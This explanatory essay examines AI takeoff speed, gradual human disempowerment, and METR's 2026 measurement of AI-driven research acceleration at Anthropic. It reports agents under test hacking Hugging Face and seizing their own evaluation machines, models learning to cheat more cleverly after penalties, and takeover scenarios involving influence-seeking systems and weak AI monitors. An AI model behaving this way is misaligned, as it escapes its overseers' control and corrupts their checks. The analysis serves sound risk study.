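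Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that when growth is accelerating, small errors in the rate can greatly change the predicted date.

### How smooth progress can end in a sudden loss of control

A modest lead can become decisive without any sudden breakthrough. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* compares AI to the technology that western European nations used to conquer much of the world. Their rifles had improved only a little each decade, but people without rifles were still at a severe disadvantage.

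Suppose two companies automate their research three months apart, and each takes 6 months to double its software efficiency for the first time. If r is 1, the leader's software stays about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. If r is below 1, that advantage shrinks. If r is 1.5, the advantage also starts at about 1.4, but it grows to 4 after two years and to nearly 15 after 27 months. The rival follows the same curve and stays three months behind, but three months of progress becomes a much larger gain as the curve steepens.

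A real leader might not keep its advantage for so long. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the recipe for it, and maybe the model itself. Theft would keep one company from pulling far ahead, but it would also give more people a system that possibly nobody knows how to control.

AI systems might also cause a sudden break by waiting until they could win, as in Yudkowsky's examples. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* argues that people could still deal with untrustworthy systems as they appeared, because each would be only slightly more capable than earlier systems, including those used to monitor it. A failure would then be more like the release of Windows Vista, Microsoft's unpopular operating system, than like world domination.

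This is a good argument if some systems misbehave before they are strong enough to succeed, and if people have time to learn from the failures. There is already some evidence of early misbehaviour. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and took control of the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely.

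Learning from such failures is harder. According to Christiano, models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and will have to rely on AI to check other AI. If the checkers were trained in a similar way, they might share the faults they were supposed to find. Developers would also have little time to investigate a failure, find a remedy and test it. In the r = 1.5 example, the sixth doubling takes less than two months.

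### Christiano in 2018 and 2026

Christiano gave his three Hinton Lectures shortly after METR published its report. The table gives his estimates from the first lecture and from his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, as Mowshowitz quotes it.

| Outcome | Period | Christiano's estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One year | About one in three | Development does not slow down |
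| Loss of control | One year | Closer to 10% than 1% | None stated |
| Loss of control | One year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |
| AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" | None stated |
| AI takeover | None stated | Something like a coin flip | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |

Christiano told his audience that estimates of the chance of an AI takeover have no quantitative model behind them and no set of similar past events to compare with. He found it hard to say whether the chance was 10% or 50%. He hoped it would be much lower than 50%, because he did not expect developers to take the very fastest route, but he considered the risk exceptionally high even with realistic government policies. He thought much of the risk lay beyond the next year.

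He argued from both the existing trend and a possible feedback loop. In the second lecture, which BetaKit reported, he said that if progress since 2018 is a guide, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything, a forecast that doesn't require an intelligence explosion. His shorter forecast draws on mathematics, where he thought AI had produced more advances in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but said companies are putting far more money and attention into automating it.

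Christiano still holds much of his 2018 view, which allowed for a gradual takeoff to be fast. One heading from his 2018 essay, which also appears in a transcript of his debate with Yudkowsky, is "Slower takeoff means faster progress". He meant that if weaker AI becomes useful earlier, the world also starts changing earlier.

Christiano has mainly changed his mind about how soon it could happen. He told Patel that he was happy with many of his old predictions, but AI had moved much faster than he expected. His 2018 forecast about world output implied several years of obvious upheaval before the most powerful systems arrived, and superintelligence within a year would leave no time for that. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the dates, Christiano now describes much the same world he might have described in 2016.

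Christiano's earliest dates are unusual even among people who worry about AI takeover. Most of the AI safety community still thinks the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

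## The case for slow loss of control through competition

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition alone could cause this, even if AI improved only in small steps. Companies, governments and individuals would hand over work and decisions because AI handled them better. Over time, people would come to live under economies and states that no longer depended on them.

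### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons that institutions serve people today, however imperfectly. The first is that people deliberately put pressure on them by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters more and is easy to overlook, because nobody has seen a society whose institutions didn't need people.

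In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and about 60% of output goes to workers, a share that has barely changed in a century. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because she earns money from her own work. If AI did the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

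Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order. Culture depends on people too, because an ideology that ruined its followers' communities tended to die out with them. This dependence has limited how destructive a culture could become and still survive, though it has not prevented atrocities.

AI can now spread culture as well. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, hostile personality and called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models adopt the same personality. Sydney did little harm, but it persisted partly because models reproduce it easily.

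Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into work that machines could not do. AI might take over nearly all mental work, including any new kinds that appear. A company that waited for a person to approve each investment would then lose business to one that didn't. Companies can copy a trained system for the price of the computers it runs on, while a human expert takes years to train. Workers who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to learn it, so fewer people have the skills and companies turn to AI sooner.

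People might grow richer during much of this. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment if people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy, and absolute disempowerment if they can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Suppose people direct 90% of spending and AI systems direct 10%. If people's spending grows by 3% a year and AI systems' spending grows by 30%, people will direct less than half of the total after ten years and about 8% after twenty. By then, their spending will have risen by 80%, and no single year will stand out as the one in which they lost control.

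Wages could be misleading too. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

### A state that lives on AI revenue

Suppose a democracy gets most of its revenue by taxing workers' wages and spending. A school programme costs $1 billion and eventually makes workers productive enough to pay $1.5 billion more in tax, so even a finance minister who cared only about the budget would fund it. Then AI takes over nine-tenths of the work the programme prepares people for. If the extra tax falls in proportion, to $150 million, the programme no longer pays for itself.

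The government still has plenty of money because it taxes the profits of AI companies. Voters want a share, so it pays every citizen an income. This solves the immediate economic problem, but the government no longer depends on workers for revenue, and citizens cannot live without its payments. A general strike that could once have emptied the treasury would now cost the government almost nothing. The AI companies have gained the bargaining power that workers used to have, and they can use it to influence laws and public opinion.

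Other checks weaken as the government automates its own work. Software replaces the officials who might have questioned a policy and the soldiers who might have refused to fire on a crowd. Surveillance lets the police break up a protest before it grows. Elections continue, but AI drafts the laws, and politicians ask AI what the existing laws mean.

The closest real examples are rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens. Their governments can be less responsive to citizens, and they can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. By contrast, the autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers and invested in schools, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

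But oil money does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, though it also taxes its workers heavily. A strong democracy that saw the change coming might preserve its institutions, at least while people still did much of the work.

Healthy institutions can correct failing ones, as when governments regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their profits to sway governments and public attitudes. Asking one institution to protect people from another can also create a new danger, because a government that censored AI propaganda, for example, would gain power over what its citizens believed. Governments that ought to restrain AI companies would also be competing with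 each other for AI's military and economic benefits.

### Other accounts of how control erodes

Christiano had described a slow loss of control six years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts by noting that trial and error works only for goals people can measure. AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which succeed. It cannot learn this way to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick test gives the answer.

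AI would therefore improve faster at reducing reported crime than at reducing actual crime. A police force that relied on it might prevent offences at first but later suppress complaints and hide its failures. For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually, choosing measures would become too complicated for people, and they would have to give that task to AI as well.

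In the second half of the essay, the slow build-up ends abruptly. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training. A system that sought influence for its own ends would perform well too, because that is how it would gain more influence. Such systems might be useful for years, until people depended on automation too heavily to recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might then start a chain of failures, and the influence-seeking systems would no longer gain anything by cooperating. The end could also be quiet, with military leaders giving an order one day and finding that it had no effect.

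The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch puts less weight on any particular system's goals. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he compares the danger to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Critch uses "robust agent-agnostic process" to mean a process like this, whose outcome hardly depends on who does what.

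His main example is a "production web". Software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that use it close deals faster, so others have to follow. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities start to trade mainly with one another, until they need nothing from companies run by people. Consumers get cheap goods, so it is hard to convince a court that anyone has been harmed. By the time everyone agrees the companies are dangerous, their facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

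Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and once with banks that automate and regulators who demand better reports. The ending stays the same because companies remain under pressure to produce more. The retellings make the idea clear, but they can't be used to test it because Critch chose the endings.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts decisive catastrophes, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. Suppose a country can recover from any shock up to size 10, and each lasting harm lowers this limit by one. The country would recover from a cyberattack of size 5 after four such harms, but not after six.

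Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous pathogens. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society breaks down in her account, whereas in Kulveit's the economy may be thriving when people lose their influence over it.

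### Whether the mechanism needs slow progress

Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can replace people in most work, and competitors who are free to use it. It could happen with or without a sudden jump in ability. If AI reached human level overnight and then stopped improving, companies would still take years to reorganise around it, and the first to do so would have an advantage.

Christiano thought faster progress would make the problems he described worse. In a very fast takeoff, companies and governments would have no time to deploy AI widely, and he expected much the same failure to happen inside an AI laboratory. In the comments on the essay, he accepted that the period of slow drift "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker, with a robot takeover following perhaps a year or so later.

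Critch says his processes can arise at any speed, and some of his examples are fast. In one, two countries have automated systems that detect and respond to attacks, and a single malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In another, automated organisations trade in a new digital currency. They have deals with almost every major company by day 150, begin building mines and factories within six months, and are covering the Earth with factories early in the second year.

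Even Critch's gradual scenario could happen fairly quickly. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with most of the danger between 2030 and 2040.

Kasirzadeh's account requires time for harms to build up, but she does not say how much. In her scenario, companies adopt AI too quickly for workers to retrain, which causes mass unemployment. Faster progress would probably make that problem worse, unless a takeover happened first.

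| Account | What erodes human control | How it ends | Does it need slow AI progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | People cannot influence institutions and may be unable to meet basic needs | No, but institutions need time to adopt AI |
| Christiano's slow drift | AI pursues measurable substitutes for what people want | No clear moment of failure | No, and fast progress makes it worse |
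| Christiano's abrupt breakdown | Influence-seeking systems take on essential work | Many systems fail together after a shock | No, and in a very fast takeoff it could happen inside one laboratory |
| Critch | Competition favours automated companies that trade with one another | The companies use up what people need to survive | No |
| Kasirzadeh | Many harms reduce society's ability to recover | A shock causes a collapse | It needs time for harms to build up, but progress need not be smooth |

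None of these accounts requires smooth progress, so smooth scaling curves are about equally likely whether the accounts are right or wrong. The curves therefore provide almost no evidence that competition would erode human control.

The pace of AI progress affects whether there is time for a slow loss of control. Suppose competition would take fifteen years to remove people's influence. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in two years, a takeover might come first, or competition might remove people's influence much faster, so the loss of control would no longer be slow. A long takeoff would leave enough time for the fifteen-year process. But the scaling curves are evidence that progress is continuous, and a continuous takeoff can still finish in two years.

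Measures of how much institutions still need people would be more useful. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They also suggest tracking how complicated new laws are, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

AI companies' safety tests look for dangerous abilities in a model. They do not measure how much of society's work people have given to AI, which gradual disempowerment depends on. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and lists only the sudden kind among those on which the companies typically base their tests.

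### Whether people would notice and resist

People may not stop their influence from shrinking, even if they see it happening. Christiano doubted that they would ever agree on when things had gone wrong, because many of them would be getting richer. He expected popular movements for reform that lacked a clear target. Some states might slow AI down, but they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that unless countries adopt limits on AI together, the strongest economies may be in the countries whose people have the least influence.

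In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds such scenarios too passive. He examined Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts in detail and concluded that both writers say too little about social mechanisms, the recurring ways in which people and institutions change what a technology does. Every feedback loop in the two accounts makes the danger worse.

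History suggests that people would resist. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly over studios' use of AI. Jedlička thinks that the skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may be better at organising than earlier workers. He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", who depend on AI for their living, and radicals whom it has left without work or a say.

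He also objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a single worldwide outcome. The United States, China and the European Union have different laws and institutions, so AI may spread at different speeds and have different effects in each.

This criticism weakens the prediction more than the mechanism. The Luddites and the Swing rioters resisted, but Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had little lasting effect. The screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI, but they succeeded because the studios still needed writers. If AI removes that need, the same strike will have much less force, so resistance is more likely to work early than late.

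Kulveit and colleagues discuss how people might resist through redistribution, regulation and democratic reform, and argue that each could fail or backfire. They give no way of telling when resistance would succeed, so it is hard to say how likely the outcome they describe is. Differences between countries also make this uncertain, because a cautious country might protect its people and set an example for others, but it would also be more vulnerable to less cautious rivals.

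Jedlička's most original point is that people react to expectations as well as events. A rumour that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, which can make the bank fail. Similarly, expecting very powerful AI could cause upheaval before such AI exists. He calls this upheaval a social singularity. Society could therefore change abruptly even if AI improved steadily. The upheaval might stop the gradual disempowerment, or it might trigger the collapse of a society already weakened in the way Kasirzadeh describes.

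### Whether owners and voters would keep their power

People would still own the companies and elect the governments, at least on paper. Kulveit and colleagues respond that such advantages can erode, citing an example from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position, yet it lost power to entrepreneurs as the economy grew around it.

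The parallel is imperfect. Most of the new wealth came from factories that the aristocrats did not own, whereas today's shareholders would own the AI companies. In addition, the aristocrats lost power to other people rather than to AIs, and many of them stayed rich.

Ownership is of little use, though, to people who cannot tell what their company is doing. In *What failure looks like*, investors try to use their profits to change the world, but their advisers only manipulate them into thinking they have. The board members in Critch's story no longer know whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. The objection would be much stronger if owners could check what their AI systems did, but even then ownership would protect mainly those with a lot of shares. Everyone else would depend on the owners' generosity or on the government.

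Voters have a similar problem. If a government comes to rely on AI instead of citizens for revenue, administration and defence, it risks much less by ignoring an election, even if the constitution hasn't changed.

### Whether aligned AI would defend people

An AI is aligned, in the usual sense, if it does what the people it works for want. People could ask aligned AI to help them protect their own influence. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, made this argument in the comments on Christiano's essay. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it at once to build better-aligned AI and to undo manipulation such as social media's pursuit of clicks. Christiano thought people would probably solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and wrote the essay about what would happen if they didn't.

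Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning each system with its own user is not enough. A company's AI may faithfully pursue the company's profits, and a government's AI may faithfully pursue the government's power, but the resulting competition can leave everyone worse off. The systems might warn their users about this, but a company that held back on its own would lose business to its rivals.

But a company can serve people without being inefficient. It could automate as fully as its competitors, trade with them on equal terms, and then spend its profits as its human owners wished. How far such a company would fall behind depends on how much serving people slows its growth. If it grew by 18% a year and a rival that started at the same size grew by 20%, the rival would be only 1.7 times as large after thirty years. If waiting for human approval cut the company's growth to 10%, the rival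 would be nearly 14 times as large.

Aligned AI could keep that disadvantage small by acting for people without waiting for their approval. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with the competition. People would then have to trust the delegates with decisions too fast or complicated for humans to check.

Shulman doubted that a society could stay partly in control for long. He thought people who still had enough power to correct the loss of control would use their AI to do so, while those without it would go on to lose nearly everything. He could imagine an exception in which the United States and China lost control to their own AI systems while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stayed under human control.

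## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

People did nearly all the research behind the smooth trends of the past decade. AI now does a growing share of that work, so the past pace may no longer be a good guide to future progress. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its research from the inside between August and October 2026.

### What the companies report

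Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each of the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Tom's Hardware also lists Anthropic's claims that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted, and that it succeeded 76% of the time on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited these numbers, which came out days after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

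In September Anthropic added that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks it completed successfully, according to Help Net Security.

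These figures measure how much work AI does, not how fast the models improve. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer the second from the first by asking how much a researcher's total output must have grown if Anthropic's staff were producing eight times as much code. Under each of the standard economic models he tried, output had more than doubled. He stressed that this was his own opinion and that others at METR disagreed.

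The answer depends on how much extra code adds to research output. If a researcher's output rises with the cube root of the code written, eight times as much code doubles the output. This assumes, as Kwa did, that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the eightfold increase is equivalent to only a fourfold one, and the researcher's output rises by about 60%.

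### What the staff report

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than that. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026. That was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

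An earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain had met with disbelief. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, such a claim would mean Anthropic could do just as well without AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, writing and thinking. The essay's author considered this very unlikely.

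People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a randomised trial that METR ran in the spring of 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They listed 246 tasks from their normal work, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether they are working faster or slower, though it does not show that AI slows programmers down now, because those tools were much weaker than today's.

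METR (2026) raised similar doubts about Anthropic's staff survey in its May 2026 review of the company's February report on the risks of its models. It judged that the survey provided little evidence about risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

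Even an accurate figure for personal productivity would overstate the effect on the company. Suppose an experiment takes four days to set up and six days to run. If AI makes the setup 12 times as fast, the whole experiment takes a little over six days instead of ten, a speedup of about 1.6 times. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that ten quick experiments can also produce nothing worth keeping.

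### METR's study of Anthropic

METR therefore looked for signs of acceleration in the models themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

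The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capabilities index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other estimates were lower, and METR's range was wide.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
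| Anthropic, in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it |

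The range from 1.1 to 2.9 matters more than the confidence interval. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. That assumption can change the result a great deal, because how much a model has improved when it starts to pass the hardest tasks depends on how much harder those tasks are. METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

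METR had reason to expect a smaller acceleration. Discoveries tend to get harder to find, and AI progress has depended heavily on growing compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to double the overall pace. According to the summary translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, team members still disagreed, though most who worked on the project came to believe in a doubling.

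### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute was still growing and contributing to progress at the same rate as before. If compute supplied half of the old progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, software supplied the other half. For the total to rise from 1 to 1.9 while compute's contribution stayed at 0.5, software's contribution must have risen from 0.5 to 1.4, which means software would be improving almost three times as fast as before.

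METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The pace had increased by 0.9 times its old value, so AI would account for about 0.7 of that 0.9, and without AI the pace would have been roughly 1.2 times the old one. Under the same assumption about compute, AI would be making software progress about twice as fast as it would be without AI. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the eightfold speedup that Davidson and Houlden expect when AI takes over all the research.

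The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but that with AI they now tried far more ideas.

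AI was still mostly an assistant. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". While people choose the experiments and interpret the results, they limit how fast the feedback loop can run. An AI that could do both would remove that limit, but others might remain, such as the supply of computers.

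METR looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would hold progress back significantly in the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed data.

### Reasons for doubt

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could describe the removed evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, only in general terms. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine it.

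Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This concern is reasonable, since revealing how to speed up research would be dangerous in the way METR fears. But the redactions also mean the public has to trust METR on the most important question.

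Readers have reasons both to trust METR and to be careful. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that, during the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

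Anthropic does not seem to have pushed METR towards a high number. In August the company's public risk report had put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa writes that in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

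A slow starting point could exaggerate the acceleration. If Anthropic had been improving at only three-quarters of its normal rate before October 2025, a later rate of 1.9 times that would be about 1.4 times normal. METR got the same figure when it included models from all developers. It suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

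Some evidence supports the idea of a slow start. When Todd examined the leap in Mythos Preview's scores in the spring, he noted that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and might simply have caught up. Epoch's trend for the best public models was also straight from September 2024 to September 2026, with no sign of a bend in October 2025. A company can double its pace without changing that line while it is catching up with the leader, but not after it takes the lead.

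The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's models are close to the top score on a growing number of them. Better scores on these tasks may not help much with research that requires deciding which problem to work on. Naam's analysis of OpenAI's data on real research tasks also supports this. He had already judged the results on those research tasks to be flat in September.

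METR's and Naam's findings are compatible. They concern different companies, and AI could speed up progress on well-specified tasks while improving much less at research as a whole. But a self-sustaining feedback loop would also need AI to get better at research as a whole, because someone still has to choose the experiments. Naam's data are therefore better evidence against a strong loop than against METR's estimate for the past year.

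METR might also have underestimated the acceleration. It listed signs that some growth rates had risen again very recently, and evidence that the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### Why public and internal models give different slopes

People outside Anthropic had less reason to suspect a lasting change because they could see only some of its models. METR also had scores for three unreleased Anthropic models, which it called Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026.

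These later models help to distinguish a one-time jump in progress from a lasting increase in its pace. If one company makes a single leap worth four months of progress and then returns to its old pace, while another moves to 1.9 times its old pace and stays there, they will have gained almost the same amount after four and a half months. After a year, the first will have made 16 months of progress at its old pace and the second nearly 23. The public record ended too early to tell which of these happened at Anthropic. The newer models made a lasting increase more plausible, but METR still could not rule out a temporary one.

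Delays in releasing models can also hide an acceleration that has already happened. For example, a company might release each model six months after its staff start using it, while an index of its progress rises by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points a year after that. By October 2026, the staff would have seen a gain of 19 points over the past year. The public would have seen a gain of 14.5 points, because the delay means that their year includes six months at the old pace and six at the new one. Progress would therefore appear to have sped up 1.9 times to the staff but 1.45 times to the public.

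The public will eventually see the full change of slope if the delay stays at six months, but may never see it if the company holds its models back for longer and longer. METR therefore dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them.

The choice of older models can also change the result. METR identified a 2022 model that Anthropic had never released. Including an early model that scored well for its time would make the old trend flatter, so the recent trend would look steeper by comparison.

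Acceleration also makes a given publication delay more serious. At 1.9 times the old pace, a six-month delay covers progress that would once have taken more than 11 months. Brinsa argues that outsiders could fall further behind in understanding the risks even if companies published their results as quickly as before.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had since passed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

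### What faster progress does to the original argument

AI progress can speed up without any single model making a sudden jump. If Anthropic released six models over a year in which it progressed at 1.9 times its old pace, each would be less than two months further ahead of the old trend than the one before. By the end of the year, the company would be about 11 months ahead of that trend.

METR's result therefore fits the gradualist account of how takeoff begins. Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that was great at it, and Anthropic seems to have the mediocre kind. The old picture of a sudden takeoff, in which little happens until a system can rewrite itself, gives no particular reason to expect a period in which AI only doubles the pace, though it doesn't rule one out.

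But the same result weakens the argument that smooth progress in the past means slow progress in the future. If AI has already doubled the pace at one company while people still direct the work, the past trend is a poor forecast for a period when people direct less of it. The acceleration also surprised some informed observers. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

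How much this should change anyone's mind depends on how much they trust the measurement. Suppose that people who expect a fast continuous takeoff would have given a 60% chance to AI doubling a leading company's pace by now, and people who expect decades of steady progress would have given it 15%. Knowing for certain that the pace had doubled would favour the first group by four to one. But suppose a study like METR's would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 30% of the time if it had not. The report would then have a 60% chance of appearing if the first group is right and about 38% if the second is, so it would favour the first group by only 1.6 to one. These numbers are invented, but the redacted evidence is so valuable because doubt about the measurement can weaken the conclusion this much.

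### How to tell a loop from a one-off gain

Two years of progress in one year would not be enough to show that a feedback loop could sustain itself. Anthropic might have made a single large gain by giving its researchers good coding assistants, after which its pace might stay at the new level or drift back towards the old one. In a self-sustaining loop, the pace would keep rising.

The next year of data could distinguish these cases. If Anthropic fell back to its old pace tomorrow, it would make 12 months' worth of progress at that pace over the next year. It would make about 23 months' worth if it kept up its present pace, and about 33 if its pace doubled again during the year. The differences are large enough to show up even on an imprecise index, provided the tests are hard enough to measure the new models.

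Several other measurements would help to identify the cause.

| Measurement | If the loop sustains itself | If the gain was a one-off |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency on a fixed amount of hardware | Each doubling takes less time than the last | Doublings take as long as before, or longer |
| Software gains compared with total research effort, human and AI | Efficiency more than doubles when total effort doubles | Efficiency less than doubles |
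| Randomised trials that withhold AI from some research tasks | Each new model saves more time | The time saved levels off |
| Success at choosing and interpreting experiments | Improves along with scores on checkable tasks | Falls behind them |
| Spending on AI agents for each unit of progress | Stays level or falls | Rises with each generation |
| Progress at other companies that use AI as heavily | They speed up too | Anthropic's gain reflects catching up or its own choices |

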